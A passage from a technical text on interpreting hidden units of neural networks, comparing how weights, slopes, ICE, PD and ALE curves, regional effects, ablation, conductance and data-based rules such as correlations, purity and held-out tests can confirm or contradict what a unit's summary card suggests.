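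A display that gives cards only to units that push the target up can hide why the target falls. In the three-unit version of |x|, 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1, the unit max(0, x + 1) has a negative output weight, so it gets no card. The visible cards would show a path weight of +2 for x and a constant, although the target falls as x rises throughout the left half of the range. The missing unit produces all of that fall. Each card could list an input's path weights through all the units, including those without cards.

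Color can add to the confusion. On these cards, red means an item's target is above the threshold. But in the loan table that Chromik and colleagues used, and in the concrete example from Samek and colleagues, red means an input raised the prediction. An analyst used to such attribution plots could misread a red bar on a card as evidence that the input pushes the target up. Different colors, or a label such as "target above 0.5", would avoid this.

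### One card before and after

The following table applies these changes to the card for max(0, x) in the two-unit network for |x|. For simplicity, the table keeps x between −1 and 1, although the real system would rescale x. The threshold for a high target is the median, 0.5. The unit covers an item if it is active for that item.

| Part of the card | Original design | Redesigned card |
|---|---|---|
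| Coverage | Bars show 50% of high targets and 50% of low targets | The same bars, and "active for 50% of all items" |
| Entry for x | Weight 1.00, average value 0.67 | "Path weight +1: raises this unit's contribution when the unit is active" |
| Correlation of x with the target | Not shown | +1.00 where the unit is active, −1.00 elsewhere, 0.00 overall |
| Histogram of x | Bars from 0 to 1, blue up to 0.5 and red above it | The same bars, and paler ones from −1 to 0, red up to −0.5 and blue above it |
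| Other units | On separate cards, if they have one | "Path weights for x through all units: +1, −1" |

Everything on the original card is correct. The average of 0.67 is above the midpoint of the active range because items with larger x have higher contribution scores. But the positive weight and the change from blue to red both suggest that the target rises with x, and nothing on the card shows that the target falls as x increases on the other side of 0.

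The redesigned card needs all three correlations. If it printed only the overall value of 0.00, an analyst might conclude that x doesn't matter, when x determines the target completely. The values inside and outside the unit's cases show that two opposite trends cancel. In other data sets, the items outside a unit's cases may contain several trends that cancel, so the paler bars are still useful. If an input doesn't vary among the unit's cases, as with the A-only unit described earlier, the card should indicate that the within-unit correlation is undefined.

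The extra figures also crowd the card. Participants in the 2024 study by Kaur and colleagues found the interactive tools burdensome, partly because the tools showed so much at once. With hundreds of inputs, a card could print all three correlations only where the within-unit and overall values differ in sign or by a large amount.

An experiment could test the redesign by giving each version to a different group of analysts and asking them what happens to the target when x rises from −0.8 to −0.4. The correct answer is that it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but someone who generalized from the original card would say it rises. The test should also include units whose signs match the overall trend. Otherwise, analysts who had learned to distrust every sign would score as well as those who understood the card.

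## Checking a unit against the model's overall behaviour

To put an overall figure on a card, an analyst has to run the whole model, because the figure can't be calculated from a unit's weights alone. Some methods take much more computation than others. All of them describe only the model, so an analyst needs separate tests to find out whether a pattern also holds in the data.

### Local slopes at every data item

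The cheapest check is to calculate an input's local slope at each data item. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope for input k at one item is

slope = Σᵢ vᵢ s′(zᵢ) wᵢₖ

Here s′(zᵢ) is the slope of the activation function at unit i's weighted sum. The formula multiplies each unit's path weight by this slope at a given item and adds the results, so the total includes any cancellation between units. The analyst can then count the items for which this total has the same sign as the path weight of the unit in question.

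This share can reveal what the mean slope hides. Suppose x is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the network computes

0.2 max(0, x) − 3.2 max(0, x − 0.9)

The slope of the prediction with respect to x is +0.2 for 90% of the items and −3 for the rest. The unit max(0, x) has a path weight of +0.2, so its sign is right for 90% of the items. But the mean slope is −0.12, because the few negative slopes are so steep. The mean would also be a misleading guide to the overall correlation between x and the prediction, which is positive (+0.54).

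The share has a weakness too, because slight slopes count as much as steep ones. In the earlier network max(0, x) + 3 max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, the sign of max(0, x) is right for half of the items, although the overall correlation is −0.71. It is therefore best to look at the whole distribution of slopes, which the NeuralSens software by Pizarroso and colleagues plots for each input. They advise putting the inputs on a common scale first, since the size of a slope depends on the units of measurement.

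For an input with two values, the analyst can switch the value and record how the prediction changes. In the network for the 200-item table, switching A from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.6 for the 40 items with B = 1 and lowers it by 0.3 for the other 160. The joint unit's path weight for A is +0.9, so its sign matches the direction of the change for only 20% of the items. The mean change across all items is −0.12, the same as the overall difference in that table.

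Slopes depend much less than weights on how a particular network divides the computation among its hidden units. Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks each with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units, starting from different random weights. Among networks with enough units to predict well, the slope measures barely differed.

A wide spread of slopes can come from a nonlinear effect of the input, which is how Pizarroso and colleagues read it. It can also come from an interaction with another input, even when the prediction for every item is a straight line in the input being studied. Plotting each slope against the input's value helps tell the two apart. In the network for |x|, items with the same x have the same slope, so the spread comes from the bend. If items with the same x had different slopes, another input would have to be involved.

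Local slopes can therefore detect units that cancel one another. Comparing a unit's cases with the remaining items also shows whether its sign holds for only part of the data. But slopes can't detect a disagreement that comes from correlated inputs. In the earlier example y = x₁ − 0.5x₂, the slope for x₂ is −0.5 at every item, which matches the weight, yet the overall correlation between x₂ and y is +0.45.

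### Effect curves

A local slope describes only a very small change. An effect curve shows the prediction over an input's whole range. To draw one for a single item, the analyst keeps the item's other inputs at their actual values, sets the input of interest to a series of values z, and records the predictions:

ICEᵢ(z) = f(z, other inputs of item i)

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Their average over all n items is the older and better-known partial dependence (PD) curve:

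PD(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, other inputs of item i)

The average can hide opposite effects. Take f = x₁·x₂, where x₁ is evenly spread between −1 and 1 and x₂ is either +1 or −1, independently of x₁. This network computes it exactly:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

When x₂ is +1, only max(0, x₁ + x₂) is active and the prediction is x₁. When x₂ is −1, only the other unit is active and the prediction is −x₁. Every ICE curve for x₁ is therefore a straight line with a slope of +1 or −1. The PD curve averages these lines, so its slope can differ from that of every individual item. If the two values of x₂ are equally common, the PD curve is 0.5z − 0.5z = 0, a flat line. If x₂ is +1 in 70% of cases, it is 0.7z − 0.3z = 0.4z.

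The next table compares these checks on four examples. In the last one, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and the unit that carries x₂ is always active.

| Prediction | Input | Path weight of one unit | Slopes with that sign | Mean slope | PD curve | ICE curves | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | x | +1 | 50% | 0 | V-shaped | All V-shaped | 0 |
| x₁·x₂, x₂ = +1 in 50% of cases | x₁ | +1 | 50% | 0 | Flat | Half rise, half fall | 0 |
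| x₁·x₂, x₂ = +1 in 70% of cases | x₁ | +1 | 70% | +0.4 | Rises | 70% rise, 30% fall | +0.40 |
| x₁ − 0.5x₂ | x₂ | −0.5 | 100% | −0.5 | Falls | All fall | +0.45 |

The top two rows have the same slopes in the same proportions, but the PD curve shows the effect in only one of them. A flat PD curve can mean that an input has no effect or that it has opposite effects on different items, and the ICE curves show which. In the bottom row, every check agrees with the path weight, and none shows the positive correlation.

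Goldstein and colleagues use 1,000 simulated items to show how an average can hide opposite effects. For each unit increase in one input, the target fell by 5 when a second input was negative and rose by 5 when it was positive. They fitted a model made of many decision trees. Its partial dependence (PD) curve for the first input was nearly flat, while the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves clearly rose or fell.

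A similar split appears in real data on house prices around Boston. The PD curve for the average age of homes in a neighborhood was almost level, with perhaps a slight fall. But the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall elsewhere. For some neighborhoods, the change was about 14% of the full range of prices.

### Effect curves for correlated inputs

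PD and ICE curves show predictions as one input changes and the others stay the same, which can create combinations that never occur in the data. If two inputs are nearly equal throughout the data, the curve for one of them includes predictions for items where it is high and the other is low. The model was not trained on such items, so its predictions may be arbitrary.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this:

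ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xₖ | xₖ = z] dz − constant

The integral runs from the input's lowest value to x. At each value z, it averages the local slope over only those items whose input is close to z, then adds up the averages along the range. The constant makes the mean of the curve 0. In practice, the calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which describes a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 for each input.
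2. For each item, subtract the prediction at the lower edge of its interval from the prediction at the upper edge, with the other inputs unchanged.
3. Average these differences within each interval and add them up from left to right.

This needs two predictions per item, while a partial dependence curve needs one per item for each point on the curve. A 50-point curve therefore needs 25 times as many predictions.

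Apley compared ALE and PD curves on 200 items with two nearly equal inputs and the target x₁ + x₂² plus noise. A network with ten hidden units predicted this target about as well as the noise allowed. Over 50 repetitions, the ALE curves were always close to the true effects, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A PD curve can therefore be wrong even when the network is accurate on the data, because the curve also depends on predictions where there are no data.

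The two curves can differ even when the model is correct everywhere. Apley takes f = x₁·x₂ again, but with normal inputs that have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is flat because x₂ averages 0. For ALE, the local slope is x₂, which averages ρz among items with x₁ = z. Adding this up gives

ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2

Apley prints this without the factor of ½, but the definition requires it. If ρ is positive, the curve is U-shaped, because the slope has the same sign as x₂, which is usually positive when x₁ is high and negative when x₁ is low. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful here, and warns against reading either without looking at the interaction. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) similarly reports that when inputs are highly correlated, importance scores that keep the correlation often differ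 drastically from those that break it.

ALE accounts for the correlations between inputs, but it still doesn't show the overall trend. For y = x₁ − 0.5x₂, the PD and ALE curves for x₂ both have a slope of −0.5. The curve that corresponds to the overall correlation is what Apley calls a marginal plot, which shows, at each value z, the average prediction among items whose input is close to z. For x₂, its slope is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3.

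Apley advises against using marginal plots to show an input's effect, because they mix in the effects of correlated inputs. That mixing is useful for checking a unit, because if the marginal plot rises while the ALE curve falls, correlated inputs cause the difference. In a linear model, the pattern of Haufe and colleagues has the same sign as the slope of the marginal plot.

### Regional effects

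ICE curves can show that an input's effect differs between items, but not which other input is responsible. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, find out by splitting the data until the curves within each part agree. Their method, GADGET, grows a kind of decision tree:

1. Subtract each ICE curve's own mean, so that only its shape remains.
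2. Measure the disagreement between the curves by adding up their squared distances from the average curve.
3. Try every threshold on every candidate input, and keep the split that leaves the least disagreement within the two parts.
4. Repeat this within each part until further splits bring little improvement.

GADGET can also work with ALE. When it does, it measures how much the local slopes vary within each interval. For x₁·x₂, a single split on x₂ removes all the disagreement, leaving x₁ with a slope of +1 in one part and −1 in the other.

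Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a network with ten hidden units. The target rose by 3 per unit of x₁ when x₃ was positive and fell by 3 otherwise. The PD curve for x₁ was almost flat. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, close to the true boundary at 0. This split removed 98.6% of the disagreement between the curves for x₁.

The test was then repeated with x₁ and x₃ correlated, 30 times for each strength of correlation. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET always split on x₃ first. At 0.9, the ALE version still did, but the PD version chose the wrong input in 30% of the runs. The networks predicted well throughout, so an analyst could not have spotted the wrong splits from their accuracy.

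In GADGET's real-data example, a model of hourly bicycle rentals predicted peaks at rush hour and a dip around midday on working days, and the opposite pattern on other days. The overall curve for the hour hid this difference, and one split removed 88% of the disagreement.

The slope can also vary between regions without changing sign. In a model of defendants' risk of violent reoffending, the predicted risk fell quickly with age for people with few previous crimes and slowly for those with more than four.

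GADGET treats the model as a black box and doesn't use the hidden units, but an analyst can still compare GADGET's regions with a unit's cases. In the network for x₁·x₂, the region with x₂ = +1 contains exactly the cases of max(0, x₁ + x₂). The unit's positive weight on x₁ is therefore correct for a group that is easy to describe.

The match is usually less exact, because a unit's boundary can run diagonally through several inputs, while each of GADGET's splits uses only one. Suppose A and B are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 in the network from the 200-item example. The joint unit max(0, A + B − 1) is active above the diagonal A + B = 1. Splitting the data at B = 0.5 gives:

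| Region | Items for which the joint unit is active | Mean slope for A |
|---|---|---|
| B above 0.5 | 75% | +0.375 |
| B below 0.5 | 25% | −0.075 |

The unit's positive sign matches the average effect in the upper region, which contains three quarters of the unit's cases. But a quarter of the items in that region have a negative slope. More splits would follow the diagonal more closely, but the regions would be harder to describe. If a unit's cases were spread equally over regions with opposite slopes, its sign would not describe any of them.

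Some splits can arise by chance or from correlations between inputs. To guard against this, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the targets and retrain the model many times, then keep only inputs whose curves disagree more than in 95% of the shuffled runs. In one test, two inputs interacted and a third was a noisy copy of one of them. GADGET sometimes split on the copy, but not after this filtering. On a spam data set, a similar procedure cut the inputs to examine from 57 to 12, and GADGET's five regions removed 67% of the disagreement.

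Regional effects are the most direct way to detect when the sign of an input's effect depends on other inputs. They don't detect a bend in the input's own effect. For |x|, all the ICE curves are the same V, which shows the bend but leaves nothing to split. Like the other curves, regional effects also miss disagreements that come from correlations alone. Retraining the network may change the regions, because two equally accurate models can learn different interactions.

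### Switching a unit off

Slopes and curves show what the model does with an input, but not how much any one unit matters to its predictions. Researchers often measure this by ablating the unit, which means replacing its output with a fixed value, and recording how the predictions change. Turner and colleagues' helpfulness measure applies the same idea to a single weight.

In a network with one hidden layer, setting a unit's output to 0 changes each prediction by exactly the unit's contribution. In deeper networks, the change also passes through later layers, so its effect is harder to predict without running the model.

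Ablating a unit can show that another unit was cancelling its contribution to the overall correlation. In the two-unit network for |x|, switching off max(0, x) leaves max(0, −x), and the correlation between x and the prediction changes from 0 to −0.89.

The result depends on the replacement value. The earlier network 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1 reproduces |x| perfectly, so its error is 0 before any ablation. Switching off one of the two units that depend on x raises the mean squared error to:

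| Unit | Output replaced with 0 | Output replaced with its average |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| max(0, x + 1) | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Setting a unit's output to 0 makes max(0, x + 1) look twice as important as max(0, x), but replacing the output with its average makes max(0, x + 1) look less important. Much of what max(0, x + 1) contributes is a constant, which the average preserves, so the average is better for studying how the unit distinguishes between items.

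Ablating a single unit can also exaggerate its importance. Suppose a network for |x| has two extra copies of max(0, x), with output weights of +10 and −10. Switching off either copy raises the mean squared error from 0 to about 16.7, but switching off both changes nothing. Testing groups of units as well as single ones helps find such pairs.

Ablation doesn't detect disagreements caused by correlated inputs, because switching off a unit that carries a suppressor also makes the predictions worse.

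### Following an input through a unit

Ablation gives a result for the whole unit, without dividing it among the inputs. Conductance, the measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed for neuron importance, follows each input through each unit. It starts from a reference item x′, moves in a straight line to the actual item x, and adds up the input's effect through the unit along the way:

conductance = (xₖ − x′ₖ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hᵢ)(∂hᵢ/∂xₖ) dα

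Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the item. With one layer of ReLU units, an input's conductance through a unit is the change in the input, times its path weight, times the fraction of the line from reference to item on which the unit is active. The conductances for all inputs and units add up to the prediction for the item minus the prediction for the reference.

For the 200-item network, with A = 0 and B = 0 as the reference, the conductances for A are:

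| Item | Through max(0, A) | Through the joint unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | −0.30 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

For the item with A = 1 and B = 1, the joint unit becomes active halfway along the line, so its conductance is half of 0.9. The table shows how the two units cancel and how the cancellation depends on B. But the size of the result depends on the reference. With a reference of A = 0 and B = 1, the joint unit is active along the whole line, and the total for A is +0.60.

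Conductance can detect effects that a local slope misses. If an output rises with an input and then levels off, the slope at the end is 0, but conductance includes the earlier rise. But conductance doesn't detect every effect. In the heart-attack unit of Dejl and colleagues, max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂), the weighted sum is negative from no symptoms to both symptoms, so both inputs have a conductance of 0.

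Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether conductance identifies the units that matter. In their image classifier, switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, was enough to change the predicted label.

In a network that rates the sentiment of sentences, conductance had an average correlation of 0.88 with the effect of ablation. A competing measure had a correlation of −0.43, because its formula leaves out two factors that can change the sign. An attribution method can therefore introduce sign errors itself.

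The sentiment network also shows that stable signs and cancellation can occur together. Over about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter pushed only towards positive or only towards negative sentiment. Yet within most of the 100 predictions that Dhamdhere and colleagues examined by ablation, filters with opposite effects largely canceled each other.

### Credit that appears on every prompt

Researchers have since developed related methods for transformers. Some calculate how much each component adds to a token's logit. Others change signals inside the model. The most notable of these is path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect.

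*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares these two kinds of evidence. Its method traces a token's logit backward and divides the credit among the components that produced it. The method keeps attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values for the given prompt, so it explains one prediction, as a contribution does.

The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The model should answer "Alice", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research with path patching had identified 26 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) that carry out this task, including some that detect the repeated name and others that suppress it.

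The credit method ranked the known connections near the top when it left out the heads in layer 0, the model's first layer. Some of these connections dropped two to four places when it included those heads. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared 100 prompts with matched controls in which no name is repeated. The next table shows the share of credit that five heads received for their input to the heads that suppress the repeated name.

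| Head | Detects repetition in the known circuit | Share, repeated name | Share, no repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Yes | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Yes | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 1, head 8 | No | 6.15% | 7.71% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | No | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Yes | 10.82% | 14.65% |

The layer 0 heads received the most credit, but they received about as much or more when there was no repeated name to suppress, which the scores for the original prompts could not have revealed. Chen and colleagues compare these heads to a bias. The heads in layers 3 and 5 received less credit but lost more than 90% of it in the controls, which links them to the task.

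A component may still be necessary even if its credit stays steady. Earlier research had identified head 1 in layer 0, yet its share rose in the controls. Similarly, in the network 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1, the unit max(0, x + 1) contributes to almost every prediction, and setting its output to 0 makes most of them wrong. Ablation can test whether the model needs a component, since a matched control only shows whether the component's role is specific to the task.

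Credit is still useful for deciding what to ablate. Chen and colleagues scored the strength of connections in language models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the scores ranked components in much the same order as the damage from cutting those connections did, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96.

Some tasks have no suitable control. Chen and colleagues also used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model has to continue with a later year, but they had no matched prompts without the task for comparison. The groups of components that earlier research had identified ranked between fourth and tenth, and reached the top four only after the researchers excluded the layer 0 components and the input embedding.

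With tabular data, an analyst can often create a control by changing one input of a real item and recalculating every contribution. In the two-unit network for |x|, changing x from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the contribution of max(0, x) from 0.5 to 0 and raises that of max(0, −x) from 0 to 0.5, so the prediction stays at 0.5. If the inputs are correlated, the changed item should still resemble real items, because otherwise the comparison, like a PD curve, relies on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

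## Checking a unit's pattern against the data

An analyst can check whether a pattern on a unit's card holds in the data by looking at the recorded inputs and targets. The network is then only a guide to which inputs and items to look at, so even an inaccurate network can lead the analyst to a real pattern.

### Three correlations side by side

The overall correlation ignores the other inputs, and the within-unit correlation ignores the items outside the unit's cases. A partial correlation uses all the items but removes what the other inputs can explain. To calculate it, one predicts both the input and the target from the other inputs by linear regression, then correlates the two sets of errors. With a single other input z, this gives

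partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the overall correlation between the input x and the target y, and so on.

The target is again x₁ − 0.5x₂, with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs and enough added noise to give the target a variance of 1. Its overall correlation is 0.6 with x₁ and 0.3 with x₂. The partial correlation for x₂ is (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = −0.375. A unit with a negative path weight for x₂ therefore matches the sign of the partial correlation but not that of the overall correlation.

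Comparing all three correlations with the sign of a unit's path weight helps narrow down the cause of a disagreement. In the table, "yes" means the correlation has the same sign as the path weight, and "no" means it is near zero or has the opposite sign.

| Overall | Partial | Within the unit's cases | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The relationship probably holds widely |
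| Yes | Yes | No | Other units outweigh this one where it is active, or the input hardly varies there |
| Yes | No | Yes | The input stands in for another one, as a noisy copy does |
| Yes | No | No | The input stands in for another one, but not among the unit's cases |
| No | Yes | Yes | Differences between groups hide a trend that each group has, as in Simpson's paradox |
| No | Yes | No | Correlated inputs hide or reverse the relationship, as with a suppressor |
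| No | No | Yes | Opposite trends cancel, as in \|x\|, or selecting the cases created the correlation |
| No | No | No | Other units cancel this one, or the network predicts poorly |

The partial correlation over the unit's cases alone can separate the two explanations in the second-to-last row. Selecting cases by their inputs can create correlations among those inputs, but it doesn't change how the target depends on them. If the partial correlation is near zero, selection probably created the pattern.

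This calculation needs more items than inputs. With 30 items and 42 other inputs, an analyst has to choose which inputs to hold fixed, and the result may depend on that choice. Small samples also make the signs of the correlations unreliable. With 30 items, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. All three correlations measure only straight-line trends, so an analyst should also plot the data.

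### Turning a unit into a rule

A unit responds to a weighted sum of all its inputs, which is hard to put into words. An analyst can replace it with a plain rule on a few inputs:

1. Take the inputs at the top of the card and, for each one, the range in which most items have high targets.
2. Join the ranges with "and".
3. Find every row in the data set that satisfies the rule, whether or not the unit is active for it.
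4. Count how many of those rows have high targets.

Visual Neural Decomposition has a range filter that counts the data points within selected input ranges. In the car data, one card pointed to old, heavy, fast American cars with many cylinders. To check whether most heavy cars from around 1970 had high horsepower, Knittel and colleagues selected those ranges of weight and model year. The filter found 27 cars, all with horsepower above the median, and they made up roughly 10% of all the cars above it.

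The rule's purity, the share of matching items that have high targets, is therefore 100%. Its coverage, the share of all high-target items that it matches, is about 10%. The other 90% of powerful cars are lighter or newer, so the rule doesn't describe them. An analyst can also make almost any rule 100% pure by narrowing its ranges until it matches only a few high-target rows, or even just one.

The 200-item example from earlier shows how purity and coverage work together. The joint unit, which is active only when A and B are both 1, corresponds to the rule in the top row:

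| Rule | Items | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 20 | 80% | 21% |
| B = 1 | 40 | 50% | 26% |
| A = 1 | 100 | 32% | 42% |
| A = 0 and B = 0 | 80 | 50% | 53% |
| All items | 200 | 38% | 100% |

Dropping one condition at a time shows what each adds. Without A = 1, purity falls from 80% to 50%, so A goes with high targets when B is 1. But A = 1 on its own has a purity of 32%, below the 38% for all items. More than half of the high targets occur when A and B are both 0. The rule is correct, but summarizing it as "A goes with high targets" would be wrong for the data set as a whole.

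The same problem arises when people describe what a neuron detects. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates for pets and is tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "dog" has a purity of 100%, because every dog activates the neuron, but it covers only two of the three images that do. "Animal" covers all three, but its purity is only 50%, because half of the animals don't activate the neuron. Only "pet" covers all three with a purity of 100%.

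Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a description fits what activates a neuron. They deleted correct labels or added wrong ones, and only five measures reliably gave the altered labels a lower score. One of the five is intersection over union, the number of items that both match the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

For a rule about data, reporting purity and coverage separately, next to the share of high targets in the whole data set, is more useful than reporting a single combined score. In the 200-item example, intersection over union is higher for a "rule" that matches every item (0.38) than for the joint unit's rule (0.20).

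One can also test the opposite conditions. In the voter survey, people who favored the border wall, wanted to repeal at least part of the Affordable Care Act and met a few other conditions mostly voted for Trump. Among people who opposed the wall, wanted at least to keep the act and were sure they had voted, 86% voted for Clinton. This makes it more likely that the first rule reflects a general trend in those opinions rather than one unusual group.

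### Why a test on the same data is too favorable

Knittel and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare the survey's unexpected group of Trump voters, 84% of whom had voted for him, with the other respondents, of whom 29.7% had. The test calculates the probability of a difference at least this large if group membership had nothing to do with the vote. That probability, the p-value, was far below 0.001.

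That calculation assumes that the analysts chose the group before looking at the data. But the network searched the survey for combinations that went with voting for Trump, and the analysts then picked an interesting card and set the ranges. A search like this finds groups that look impressive even in random data. If 20 units each suggested one rule and none reflected a real relationship, the chance that at least one would pass an ordinary 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Adjusting the ranges raises that chance further.

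Searching through many possible rules can't explain this result. For a group of about 300 people, the p-value is below 10⁻⁷⁰, and it would still be below 10⁻⁵⁵ if multiplied by 10¹⁵ to correct for choosing the best of that many rules. The 84% is probably somewhat too high, because the analysts chose the ranges after seeing the votes.

The search matters much more for small groups and modest differences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls a cautionary neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, several common ways of interpreting neural networks similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper argues for testing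 each finding against a meaningful alternative.

One way to check the rule on a unit card is to compare it with rules found in data with shuffled targets. The analyst can retrain the network on the shuffled data many times and record the purity of the best rule each time. If equally good rules often appear, the original rule is weak evidence. The comparison is fair only if the analyst uses the same fixed procedure to choose the ranges in every run.

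### Testing on rows the network has not seen

The simplest remedy is to split the data before training. The analyst uses one part to train the network, read the cards and write the rules, then tests the rules unchanged on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly advise testing neuron descriptions on data that wasn't used to produce them. Rows that belong together, such as repeated measurements of one patient, should stay in the same part.

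Suppose a data set has 2,000 rows, 30% of them with high targets, and the analyst splits it in half. The network has 20 units, each of which suggests a rule, and the analyst checks the five best rules on the test half. Testing five rules makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance, so each must meet a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%. The next table shows three of the five rules, each of which matches 40 rows in each half.

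| Rule | High targets, first half | High targets, test half | p-value, test half | Passes at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 0.0000002 | Yes |
| 2 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0.03 | No |
| 3 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 0.42 | No |

Rule 2 shows why the split is useful. Its p-value in the first half is 0.0009, which would pass even after a correction for all 20 units (0.05 / 20 = 0.0025). But that correction doesn't account for the many ranges the analyst could have chosen. In the test half the ranges are fixed, so the correction only has to cover the five rules. Rule 2 may still be real, but confirming it would take more data. Rule 3 had a p-value of 0.006 in the first half and almost no effect in the test half.

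Correcting for a long list of candidates costs less than one might expect. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same correction when they choose the concept that best matches a neuron. If the measure is accuracy, the margin of error that holds for every candidate at once is

margin = √(ln(2C / δ) / 2n)

where C is the number of candidates, n is the number of data items and δ is the accepted chance of an error. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one candidate and 7.3 points for 1,000. For purity, however, n is only the number of items that match the rule, so a narrow rule has a wide margin.

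Splitting the data leaves fewer rows for finding patterns, which can make small groups impossible to test. The voter survey is large enough, because each half would contain about 150 members of the unexpected group, giving a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a share of 84%. A successful test would still apply only to people like those in the survey. Checking whether the pattern holds in another election would require new data.

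### Retraining the network

A pattern can also depend on the network's random starting weights. Knittel and colleagues acknowledge that each run can give slightly different results, and that several ways of grouping the data can be equally valid, particularly when the inputs depend on one another. An analyst can check this by training the network with several random seeds and counting how often the pattern appears.

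Units have no fixed order, so the analyst first has to match them between runs. It is better to compare the units' cases than their weights, because different weights can produce the same output. If a unit has 40 cases, its closest match in another run has 44, and they share 35, the overlap is 35 / (40 + 44 − 35) = 0.71. The analyst can set a minimum overlap, such as 0.7, and count the runs that contain a match.

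Another option is to match units between networks by adapting a method from *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018). The method describes each unit by its correlations with every input and output over the whole data set. Watanabe uses it to group similar units within one network, and treats two units as having the same role if all their correlations are equal or exactly opposite.

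Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a pattern returns. If it returns in eight of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A low rate also doesn't prove that a pattern is false. In the tests in Knittel's dissertation, a real pattern appeared in only three runs out of ten under some settings.

A high rate isn't proof either, because every run uses the same rows, and every network may find a pattern that exists in them by chance. Retraining therefore can't replace a split sample. To see how much the result depends on the rows, the analyst can also redraw them at random with replacement before each run, a method called bootstrapping.

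### How stable units and explanations are

Little evidence exists on how often unit cards reappear when an analyst retrains the network on real data. The closest evidence for tabular data concerns which inputs a network relies on. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks on data sets such as recordings of spoken letters. In each group they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the units temporarily switched off during training, or all three.

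They then compared networks of nearly equal accuracy on items where the networks made the same prediction. The networks often differed in which inputs they relied on most. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement.

Some of the instability can come from the explanation method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of retraining a model and rerunning SHAP on the same model. Retraining generally mattered more on two small data sets, with 392 and 988 rows, and rerunning SHAP mattered more on two with about 45,000. When SHAP was run repeatedly on one credit risk model for the same applicant, the top-ranked input differed in 43% of pairs of runs. A unit's contributions involve no random sampling, so if a card changes after retraining on the same rows, the network has changed.

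The hidden units, or features, of sparse autoencoders provide more direct evidence. These networks resemble the transcoders described earlier, but reconstruct a language model's activations instead of imitating an MLP. Researchers usually match features between runs by the direction of their weight vectors, and often require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 96 seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compared five seeds for a tiny autoencoder.

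| Source | Features in each autoencoder | How many returned |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | About 131,000 | 30% shared between seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% for an average pair of seeds |

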